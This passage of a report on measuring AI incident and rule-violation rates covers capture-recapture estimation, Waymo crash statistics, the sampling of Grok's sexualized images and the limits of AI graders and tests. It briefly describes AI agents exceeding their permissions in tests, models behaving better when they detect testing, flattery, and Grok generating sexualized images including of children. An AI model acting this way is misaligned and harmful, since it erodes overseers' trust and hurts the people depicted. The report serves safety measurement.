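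The choice of usage measure matters just as much. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, more than quadrupling. AIID's incident count rose 1.55-fold, so incidents per dollar would have fallen to less than 40% of their 2024 level. But a company may spend more because it has moved from chatbots to agents, which use far more computing power per task. Spending would then grow faster than the number of tasks, and the fall in incidents per dollar would exaggerate any fall in incidents per task.

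The ratio of incidents to use also gives a wrongly addressed email the same weight as a death. Trout and colleagues believe the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, and contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2025. The ratio could therefore fall for several years while the cost of an insurer's claims rose.

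## Can overlapping lists reveal the events that no list recorded?

When two lists cover the same events, researchers can use the size of the overlap to help estimate how many events are on neither list. Biologists count animals this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and check how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Biologists call the method capture-recapture, and researchers who apply it to people usually call it multiple systems estimation. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, cite an 1896 paper on young plaice in a Danish fjord as an early example. Statisticians have since presented such estimates at the trials of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, and of Guatemala's General Ríos Montt.

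### Two lists with 50 killings in common

Suppose a church group lists 200 killings in a region, a newspaper lists 150, and 50 are on both lists. The newspaper caught 50 of the church group's 200 killings, or a quarter. If it also caught a quarter of all the killings in the region, its 150 are a quarter of the total, so the total is 600:

total = 200 × 150 / 50 = 600

The two lists together contain 300 different killings, which leaves another 300 that neither recorded.

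This works only under four assumptions:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of events. If the newspaper also covers a neighbouring region, its extra entries can't match anything on the church group's list, and the estimate will be too high.
- The analyst matches the entries correctly. Overlooking 10 of the 50 shared killings raises the estimate to 750, while wrongly matching 10 pairs of different killings lowers it to 500.
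- The lists are independent, so a killing's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. If the newspaper gets stories from the church group, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- Every killing has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If both lists tend to include well-known victims, they will overlap heavily even if their compilers never spoke to each other, and the estimate will be too low. If the church group mostly hears about killings by soldiers and the newspaper mostly reports killings by guerrillas, the lists will share few victims and the estimate will be too high.

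### What a third list adds

With a third list, an analyst can check whether the first two are related. Suppose a hospital in the same region lists 210 killings.

| Church group | Newspaper | Hospital | Killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | No | No | 110 |
| No | Yes | No | 70 |
| No | No | Yes | 120 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

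Among the killings the hospital recorded, the newspaper reported 20 of those on the church group's list and missed 40, so the odds of being reported were 20 to 40, or 0.5. For killings the church group missed, the odds were 30 to 120, or 0.25. The odds of appearing in the newspaper were therefore twice as high for killings on the church group's list, so the two lists were not independent.

If the odds also doubled among killings that the hospital missed, the unknown number *x* satisfies:

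30 / 110 = 2 × (70 / *x*)

This gives *x* = 513. Adding the 420 recorded killings brings the total to about 933, compared with 600 from the first two lists alone.

This is a simple case of a log-linear model. Such a model describes the number of events in each row of such a table using an effect for each list and for each combination of lists the analyst chooses. Here the analyst includes every pair of lists but assumes that the link between any two is the same whether or not an event is on the third.

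Nobody can test that assumption with these lists, because the test requires the unknown number in the last row. Suppose that, among killings the hospital missed, being on the church group's list had no effect on the odds of being on the newspaper's. The total would then be about 677. If being on the first list quadrupled those odds, the total would be about 1,447. Both alternatives fit the seven known counts perfectly, as does the original assumption.

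More lists help the analyst detect more complicated relationships between them. With seven lists, for example, a recorded event can appear in any of 127 combinations of lists. But the analyst must still assume that some pattern in the recorded events also holds for the unrecorded ones. As Manrique-Vallier and colleagues explain, the quality of the estimate depends crucially on how well a model fitted to the recorded events applies to those on no list. The overlaps provide no information about events that had no chance of being listed, such as killings in a village with no survivors or outside witnesses.

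### The dead in Peru

The best-known dispute over the method concerns Peru's war of 1980 to 2000 between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The country's truth commission had six lists of victims: its own, one each from the national ombudsman and the Red Cross, and three from human-rights organisations. A team matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. In 2003, Patrick Ball and other statisticians working for the commission estimated that 69,280 people had died, with a 95% range of 61,007 to 77,551. On that estimate, more than two-thirds of the dead were missing from all six lists.

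The lists differed on who was responsible. The commission attributed 51% of the deaths on its list to the Shining Path and 34% to the state. One of the human-rights organisations attributed 2.5% to the Shining Path and 92.5% to the state. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) explains that human-rights groups had largely ignored Shining Path violence before the commission began its work.

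The lists of Shining Path killings overlapped very little. The commission's list contained 9,034 of the 9,336 documented killings, and in most regions the other lists had too few to support an estimate. So the statisticians estimated the combined number of killings by the state and the Shining Path, estimated the state's killings separately, and subtracted the second figure from the first. This gave estimates of 31,331 deaths for the Shining Path and 20,458 for the state. The statisticians grouped victims of unknown perpetrators with victims of smaller armed groups in a third category.

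In 2019, Silvio Rendón objected to both the subtraction and the third category. He estimated Shining Path killings directly in the regions where the lists overlapped enough, extrapolated to the rest of the country, and treated unknown perpetrators as missing information. He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and concluded that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path, to which the commission had attributed the largest share of the deaths.

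Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied the same year, and HRDAG's *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* calls Rendón's method technically unsound. Ball was defending his own earlier work, but the reply's main evidence came from a government survey of victims that the commission did not have. Adding the survey to the earlier lists brought the number of documented Shining Path victims to 17,687, more than the 15,089 Rendón had estimated in total, including undocumented ones.

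That comparison also depends on correct matching, because 17,687 would be too high if some people were counted twice. For Rendón's total to be possible, the survey and the earlier lists would have to share at least 6,689 Shining Path victims. Manrique-Vallier and Ball found about 4,091, so they would have to have missed at least roughly 2,600. That seems unlikely, because they matched aggressively and found 619 duplicates that the survey's own staff had overlooked.

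Rendón's estimate was probably too low because of how he chose his regions. Only nine of the 59 had enough overlap for a direct estimate, and a larger overlap produces a lower estimate. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 killings and two independent lists, of 50 and 40 killings. The lists in each region would share two killings on average, but by chance they share four in the first region and none in the second. The formula gives 500 killings for the first region and no answer for the second. An analyst who assumes the second region resembles the first will report half the true total.

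Manrique-Vallier and Ball found a similar error in Chungui, a district where one local organisation had documented many Shining Path killings. When they left out that organisation's list and applied Rendón's method to the others, they got an estimate of 206 killings, with a 95% range of 204 to 208. The full set of lists already contained 422 killings.

Rendón was right, and HRDAG agrees, that analysts should treat unknown perpetrators as missing information. Somebody killed each of these victims, probably the state or the Shining Path in most cases.

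### How much the model matters

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues then made new estimates from all seven lists, which together document 34,962 victims. Their model assumes that victims belong to hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list, and that the lists are independent within a group. They estimated the likely groups from the patterns of overlap and, in the same calculation, estimated who was responsible when a record didn't name the perpetrator.

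| Estimate | Total deaths | 95% range | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission, 2003 | 69,280 | 61,007–77,551 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendón, 2019 | about 48,000 | – | 15,089 | More than the Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, recommended | 58,234 | 56,741–61,289 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, alternative | 65,958 | 61,462–75,387 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

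The last two rows use the same data and model, and differ only in the starting assumption about how likely a list was to record a victim. The recommended version mildly favours higher probabilities, while the alternative makes no such assumption in most regions. This small change moves the total by more than 7,000 deaths, and the two 95% ranges don't overlap. Each range shows how uncertain the total is if the starting assumption is correct, so a reader who sees only one range will underestimate the real uncertainty.

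Separating victims by region changed the estimate even more. The researchers first separated victims by perpetrator but not by region and estimated a total of 80,562. Dividing the country into 12 regions reduced the total to 64,212, mostly because the estimate of the state's victims fell from 33,840 to 17,621. They then divided some regions further. To avoid choosing boundaries that produced a result they liked, two of them ran the calculations while the third drew the boundaries without seeing the results.

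The choice of model also changed local estimates. In central Ayacucho, where the war began, the lists contained 3,533 killings by the state. A log-linear model estimated 7,699 and the hidden-group model 4,367. The researchers preferred the lower figure because the log-linear model fitted the recorded patterns badly. The poor fit is a good reason to distrust the higher figure, but a model that fits the recorded deaths well can still be wrong about the unrecorded ones.

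To handle the differences between the Peruvian lists, *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) instead assumes that the lists are independent only among victims with the same recorded characteristics, such as where they died. This is more plausible than assuming independence across the whole country, but it can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

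The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state has held up better than the estimated total killed. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put the probability that this finding is correct at practically 100% under their recommended assumption and about 90% under the alternative.

### Syria's civilian dead

The United Nations used the method to estimate civilian deaths in the Syrian war. Its human-rights office, OHCHR, had previously listed 350,209 identified people killed between March 2011 and March 2021, but still had to establish how many were civilians. In 2022 it estimated that 306,887 civilians had died, according to UN News (2022). It had detailed records of 143,350 of these deaths and estimated the other 163,537 statistically.

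The second figure includes both deaths that nobody recorded and deaths whose existing records were missing details, which the office filled in by imputation. In a UN briefing, the office said it used multiple systems estimation for the deaths with no record and acknowledged that this part was uncertain.

### Ten thousand AI incidents, 474 estimated

An analyst could match the entries in AIID, AIM and AIAAIC and apply the same formula. No one seems to have published such an estimate, and it would probably be far too low because the three databases draw on much the same press. They are all likely to include a famous incident and miss an obscure one.

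Suppose 10,000 incidents occur in a year. 200 of them go viral, and each of two databases has a 90% chance of recording each one. The other 9,800 are obscure, and each database has a 1% chance of recording each of those. The editors never communicate, and neither database copies from the other.

| | Viral | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Expected on each list | 180 | 98 | 278 |
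| Expected on both lists | 162 | about 1 | about 163 |
| Formula's estimate | 200 | 9,800 | about 474 |

The formula gives the right answer for each group separately but is wrong by a factor of 21 when the groups are combined. An analyst who saw only the totals would think that each database had caught 59% of all incidents, when it had caught less than 3%. The estimate is so high because the two databases share many incidents, almost all of them viral stories.

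Separating the two groups first, perhaps by the number of news articles about each incident, would solve the problem in theory. But the estimate for obscure incidents would then depend on how many of them the databases share, and the expected number is one. If they shared two, the estimate would be 4,802 instead of 9,800. More than a third of the time they would share none, and the formula would give no answer.

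Adding a third database with the same chances of recording each kind of incident doesn't necessarily help. The log-linear model used for the church group, newspaper and hospital would give a total of about 27,500, nearly three times the truth. Most incidents in the third database are viral, while nearly all the incidents it omits are obscure. Being in the first database multiplies the odds of being in the second by about 48 among incidents the third includes, but only by about 17 among those it omits. The model wrongly applies the factor of 48 to both groups, yet it would still fit all seven observed counts exactly.

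A two-list estimate that is too low can still be useful as a minimum. Here, the databases contain about 393 different incidents between them, so the estimate of 474 is a slightly better lower bound. It is a lower bound only if both databases tend to record the same incidents and the analyst matches their entries correctly. If one specialised in deepfakes and the other in workplace disputes, the estimate could be too high, as with Peruvian lists that focused on different perpetrators.

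### Databases that feed one another

The real databases also share entries more directly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared AIID and AIAAIC as of May 2024, when AIID had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of AIID's incidents, about 4%. Those 25 are almost certainly on both lists, but an analyst who used the formula would treat them as independent discoveries. AIID's most common sources were large news outlets, led by the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*, which AIAAIC's contributors presumably read too.

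Matching entries would also be difficult. Agarwal and Nene found only six types of information that both databases record: an ID number, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). The ID numbers don't help because each database assigns its own. Many AIID entries don't name the AI system, so an analyst would often have to use a headline, a short description and an approximate date to decide whether two entries describe the same deepfake scam.

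Missed matches raise the estimate. If the analyst in the viral example recognised only 100 of the 163 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 474 to about 773. This is closer to the truth only because the missed matches partly offset the original underestimate.

The databases also cover different populations. One AIAAIC entry concerns scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene judge that this doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident. An entry outside AIM's scope can't appear in AIM, so its absence doesn't help estimate how many eligible incidents AIM missed.

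Aviation researchers have better data, but one recent project still had to abandon the method. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, combined accident records from 128 sources into a database of 279,485 occurrences. He planned to compare it with two worldwide compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and estimate how many events all three had missed. But he then added records from both to his own database, so the comparison would have measured part of the database against itself.

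Kolomiiets points out that a more complicated model can't fix this. A log-linear model can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but it can't make a list independent of a database that contains it. The AI databases depend less on each other, because AIAAIC supplied only a small share of AIID's entries. An analyst could remove the 25 incidents that AIAAIC submitted, but not the influence of journalists whose articles reached both databases.

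Even aircraft records can be hard to match. Most have a date, and many have a registration number that identifies the aircraft. Where the number was missing, Kolomiiets's software proposed matches from other details. In a sample of 30 proposed matches from a deliberately difficult group, four were wrong. One of these paired two military transport planes of the same type that crashed on the same day with the same number of deaths, one in Indiana and the other in Burma. He changed the rules so that a person would check such cases. Reports of deepfake scams can be harder to match because the scams often have no equivalent of a registration number and many follow nearly the same script.

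### Which other lists could work?

A better second list would come from people who don't depend on the news. Court filings are one possibility for serious harms, and they are easier to match because they name the parties, give dates and often quote the conversation. But lawsuits attract press coverage, and a family may decide to sue after reading about a similar case, so the overlap between court filings and AIID would probably be too large and the estimate too low. Court filings would also include very few violations that harmed nobody, since these rarely lead to lawsuits.

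A survey of randomly chosen users could find incidents that no journalist or lawyer had heard about. Respondents would need to share the conversation, or at least enough detail to match it to incidents on other lists, and many would reasonably refuse. The survey would also miss any violations that users had not noticed.

The public databases may be too small for such a comparison. If AIID records about three in a million harmful chatbot replies about self-harm, as estimated earlier, a survey would have to find more than 300,000 such replies before an analyst could expect one of them to be in AIID. The method might work for deaths, which are probably recorded much more completely, but not for everyday violations.

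A developer could make two lists from its logs, such as conversations that users complained about and conversations that an automated classifier flagged. It would first have to define the population, for example all conversations with one model in one month in which the model broke one particular rule. Matching the lists would be easy because the developer can give every conversation its own number.

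Suppose users complained about 300 of these conversations, the classifier correctly flagged 2,000, and 60 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 10,000. The true number is probably higher, because a blatant violation is more likely both to annoy a user and to trigger the classifier. Mild flattery might do neither, in which case it would be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

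The developer could avoid this problem by replacing one of the lists with a random sample. If reviewers read a randomly chosen 1% of the conversations, obvious and subtle violations have the same chance of being in the sample, whether or not a user complained. If the reviewers can recognise the violations they read, the developer can estimate the total by multiplying their count by 100, and no longer needs a second list.

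## What data would give a rate of specification violations?

A developer that reviews a random sample of its logs can calculate a violation rate, because it knows how many conversations its reviewers read and how many of those broke a rule. Outsiders rarely know either number. Self-driving cars in the United States are probably the best-documented exception among AI systems. Their operators must report crashes to the government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive.

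### Crashes per million miles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects the reports under its Standing General Order. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that they are useful for monitoring but can't show which cars are safer without a measure of exposure, in this case mileage.

In September 2026, Waymo updated its figures to cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the rates from Waymo's safety page, with the company's estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

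| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and human drivers' crashes from state police databases. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68% (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). With so few crashes, the true rate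 could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate.

### Human crashes that never reach the police

Both comparisons have to account for Waymo's crashes being more likely to be recorded than human drivers' crashes. Waymo must report any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury, and its cars' sensors detect very light impacts. In 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Human drivers often report nothing. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and an even larger share of crashes that only damage property.

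Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury rate for human drivers. Without the adjustment, that rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The company admits that a national estimate may not suit every city. But even if the police recorded every injury crash involving human drivers, Waymo's rate would still be much lower, so an error in the adjustment can't reverse the result.

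Teoh and his co-authors instead removed Waymo's minor crashes, judging from the written reports which crashes were serious enough for a police report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they classed about 22% of the reports they examined as "yes" or "maybe". This method may be unfair to Waymo, because it counts every Waymo crash that warranted a police report but only the human crashes that received one. The police were involved in only about two-thirds of even the crashes that the IIHS team considered clearly reportable.

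Local differences in recording matter too. Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Waymo's own data fit that explanation, since its advantage in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco, at 90%. The two comparisons cover different years, though, so something else may have changed.

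Waymo's cars and human drivers also don't cover quite the same roads. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, Jacobs reports. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so Waymo could beat it without being safer than a careful, sober driver.

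Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were liability claims, which depend on who caused the crash. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Comparing liability claims would therefore favour Waymo more than comparing all crashes would.

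All these sources show an advantage for Waymo, though their estimates of its size differ. They can agree on the direction because the mileage is known and the plausible recording errors are much smaller than the gap between the rates.

### Crash reports without miles

Most other operators don't publish their mileage, and the federal order doesn't require it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers want better federal reporting as driverless cars spread.

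Jang studied what share of crashes were of each type, which can be done without knowing mileage. He started with 3,773 filings from all operators and had 2,450 incidents after removing duplicates, crashes in car parks, and cases where the automation was off or there was no real crash. For the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, he could compare the mix of crash types with a national sample of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers.

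The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges come from using several definitions of a reportable crash, and Jang claims a difference only where it holds under all of them.

An analyst could make a similar comparison of incidents involving two AI models if she had good reason to think each type of incident was about as likely to be recorded for one as for the other. She couldn't use it to determine which model was safer, though. If a car company's vehicles began having twice as many crashes of every type, the mix of crash types would stay the same.

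Jang also shows how mandatory reports can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver when nobody is driving, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A researcher who treated only "None" as driverless would count 456 driverless incidents over the four years, 455 of them Waymo's.

Towing caused a different problem. Across the full set, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Self-driving cars usually aren't the more badly damaged vehicle, but their operators tow them whenever they can't resume driving, even after light damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared 10.3 times as common among self-driving cars as among human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious.

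AI developers could easily create the same kinds of mismatch. One developer might record a violation whenever its model writes a forbidden reply, and another only when the reply gets past a filter and reaches the user. Both could obey a reporting law and still publish figures that can't be compared directly.

### Voluntary reports of drug reactions

When reporting is mostly voluntary, many events can go unreported, as happens with adverse drug reactions. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies that used intensive data collection as a second source to estimate how many reactions the reporting systems missed. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites their review for under-reporting rates as high as 94%.

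Doctors leave many of the worst reactions unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Researchers in Canada found 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. In a study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, doctors had reported 47.5% of cases. At one Australian hospital, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

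The 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis in the first study would have produced about 27 reports, and the 80 anaphylaxis patients in the second would have produced about 38. A count of reports can therefore rank two problems in the wrong order, since the first study found more than eight times as many cases. A known recording probability can correct the count. Dividing 27 by 0.04 gives roughly the 674 episodes, and dividing 38 by 0.475 gives the 80 patients. The studies covered different populations, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

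Researchers could calculate these probabilities because hospitals had records of the patients whether or not anyone filed a report. For AI models, the closest equivalent is a random sample of their outputs.

### Twenty thousand images from Grok

Outsiders had a rare chance to take such a sample in January 2026, because Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was publicly posting images on X that it had created at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days beginning 29 December. It found that about 65% were sexualized and identified 101 sexualized images of children, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

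The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table showing CCDH's calculation. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images. CCDH scaled that share up to the approximately 4.6 million images Grok had made and estimated that 3,002,712 of them were sexualized. The same method gave an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates the overall rate as 190 sexualized images a minute.

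Sampling error is small for the first estimate, at about 30,000 images either way. It is proportionally larger for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Their true total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

The definition of "sexualized" probably introduces more uncertainty than the sampling. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a separate set of more than 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal clothing. The Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate works out to 273,000 a day, but it also includes men and children. All three groups used AI models to help classify the images. Their results are close enough to establish that Grok produced sexualized images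 on a huge scale, but the "three million" figure is less exact than it looks.

The estimate isn't a violation rate. A sexualized picture of an adult may or may not have broken xAI's rules, depending on what those rules said and whether the picture showed a real person who hadn't agreed to it. The sample also contained only images Grok had made, so it left out requests Grok had refused. Suppose users made 100 requests for forbidden images and Grok refused 90 of them. A sample of images would contain only the ten failures and wouldn't show that Grok usually obeyed the rule. AI Forensics also examined 50,000 user requests, which are closer to the denominator a violation rate needs.

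One entry on this episode in the AIM database, OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), covers the images, the investigations in Brazil and California, and the new restrictions that followed. It summarizes the story reasonably well, but nobody could use it to estimate that there were three million images. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, exceed what individual incident reports can measure, and they recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead.

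CCDH could draw its sample only because Grok posted the images in public. Engadget notes that the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in photos after X restricted the feature on 14 January, and a sample of public posts can't measure that. Only the developer, or somebody it gives access to, can take a random sample of private conversations.

### Ten violations in 100,000 conversations

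Sexualized images were so common in CCDH's sample that moderate classification errors would have made little difference. If the true share was 65%, a classifier that missed 10% of the sexualized images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would have given an estimate of about 60%. When violations are rare, the same kinds of error can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a developer uses an AI model to grade a sample of 100,000 conversations, ten of which contain a violation. The model flags 80% of the real violations (its sensitivity) and passes 99.9% of the conversations that broke no rule (its specificity).

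| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No violation | about 100 | about 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 108 | about 99,892 | 100,000 |

Only about 7% of the flags are correct. A developer that reported the flagged share as its violation rate would give a figure almost 11 times too high, even though its grader is right about 99.9% of the time.

In principle, the developer can correct the figure by subtracting the expected false alarms and dividing by the sensitivity:

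estimated violations = (108 − 100) / 0.8 = 10

But this works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the real specificity were 99.95%, there would be about 50 false alarms, and 108 flags would imply about 72 violations. To tell the two specificities apart, the developer would have to test the grader on tens of thousands of conversations known to be free of violations. Testing 10,000 would not be enough, because the developer would expect ten false alarms at 99.9% and five at 99.95%, and that difference is too small to rely on. Even if the developer knew the specificity perfectly, chance could easily raise or lower the number of false alarms by 20, which is twice the number of real violations.

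Having people read the 108 flagged conversations is better, and would take a few days at most. If they judge correctly, they will confirm the eight real violations and discard the rest, but they still won't know how many the grader missed. If they also read a random 1,000 of the unflagged conversations, they will almost certainly find no violations, since there are only two in nearly 100,000. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to three in 1,000, or about 300 in the whole unflagged group. On this evidence, the sample could contain anything from eight violations to more than 300.

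The "three" comes from the rule of three. If the violation rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A developer that carefully checks 100,000 conversations and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than three in 100,000. If its grader catches only 80% of violations, the limit rises to 3.75 in 100,000. At three in 100,000, a billion conversations would include 30,000 violations.

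To estimate a rate to within about 20%, a developer needs to find around 100 violations. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, finding that many requires a sample of about a million conversations. At one minute each, reading them would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

The developer can read far fewer conversations by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute picks out the 10,000 most suspicious conversations in a million. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of these and find 50 violations, which implies about 500 in that group. They then read a random 30,000 of the other 990,000 and find none, so that group probably contains no more than about 99. The total is roughly 500 to 600, before allowing for sampling error in the first group. Reviewers have read 31,000 conversations in all. A random sample of that size from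 the full million would contain only about 16 violations, too few for a precise estimate.

Developers can also test a grader by changing texts in ways that should or shouldn't affect the verdict. Jang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, making 12 kinds of edit to 50 crash reports and asking the model to judge whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. When he added something that mattered, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, the model raised its rating in 94–100% of cases. When he made edits that it should have ignored, it changed its rating about 18% of the time. Replacing the company's name changed 14% of ratings.

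Many of those crashes may have been borderline, so a grader might be more consistent when looking for blatant violations. Sensitivity to the company's name is still a weakness in a grader that might have to compare companies.

The source of the text also matters. The operators wrote the crash reports, and the model tended to adopt their account. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven, even though Jang had told it to rely on the point of contact. The model also rated 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the text never mentioned the airbag. A grader of AI conversations should therefore read the transcript rather than the developer's summary.

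### Why a test score is not a violation rate

Developers and researchers also measure compliance by writing prompts that put a model in situations where it might break a rule, then grading its replies. The prompts are deliberately difficult because everyday questions would produce few failures. As a result, the failure rate depends on which situations the testers chose and how many prompts they wrote for each.

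Suppose a test of the rule against flattery has 300 prompts in each of three categories. The table gives invented failure rates for two models and the share of real conversations in each category.

| Situation | Share of the test | Share of real use | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for an opinion | 33.3% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| User argues with the answer | 33.3% | 4.5% | 10% | 6% |
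| Long conversation with a distressed user | 33.3% | 0.5% | 30% | 12% |
| **Failure rate in the test** | | | **14%** | **7.3%** |
| **Failure rate in real use** | | | **2.5%** | **4.1%** |

Model B looks almost twice as good in the test but breaks the rule more often in real use, because it does worse in the most common situation. Both results are correct. Somebody worried about distressed users should prefer Model B, but the last row shows how often people get a flattering answer.

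If developers published how much of their traffic fell into each category, outsiders could calculate a violation rate for real use by multiplying each category's failure rate in testing by its share of traffic and adding the results. The total would still be approximate. Within a category, testers may write harder prompts than users do. The tested model may lack the instructions that an app's builder would add, or the filters that catch some bad replies before users see them. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

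The earlier self-harm estimate had the same weakness because it relied on OpenAI's grades for "challenging" conversations. OpenAI could fix this by grading a random sample of ordinary conversations.

Tests of AI agents are even further from everyday use. A tester may give an agent a task that it can finish only by exceeding its permissions, and find that it exceeds them in 10% of runs. That shows the agent can commit the violation and sometimes does under those conditions. To turn the 10% into a deployment rate, we would need to know how often real users put agents in a similar position, which might be once in ten tasks or once in 10,000.

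Tests are better than random samples for studying violations that are extremely rare in everyday use but could be disastrous. Even a sample of a million conversations may contain no example of such a violation, while a test can create the dangerous situation hundreds of times. The developer would then have a good estimate of how often the model fails in that situation, but not of how often the situation arises.

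### Tracing known violations to a database

Incident databases could still contribute to an estimate if someone measured what share of violations they record. Road-safety researchers do something similar when they link police and hospital records. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) reviews studies showing that police files omit injured people they should include, and that under-reporting varies with crash severity and the type of road user.

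For AI, the work would have five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations, find the violations, and sort them by type.
2. Search the incident database for each of these violations.
3. For each type, divide the number found in the database by the number searched for. This gives the recording probability, q.
4. Check the database's own entries of that type against the logs, to find the share that describe genuine violations.
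5. Multiply the number of entries by the genuine share and divide by q.

The figures below are invented, and each entry covers a single violation.

| Type of violation | Known violations | Found in database | q | Entries in database | Genuine share | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent damages another company's systems | 100 | 20 | 20% | 300 | 90% | 1,350 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 120 | 50% | 6,000 |
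| Excessive flattery | 10,000 | 0 | Below 0.03% | 4 | 50% | No estimate |

In the raw entries, damage by agents is two and a half times as common as dangerous medical advice, but after the correction, the medical advice is more than four times as common. The estimate for medical advice is imprecise because it depends on ten matches, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 3,300 to 12,500 violations. For flattery, the recording probability could be three in 10,000 or practically zero, so the four entries put no upper limit on the number of violations.

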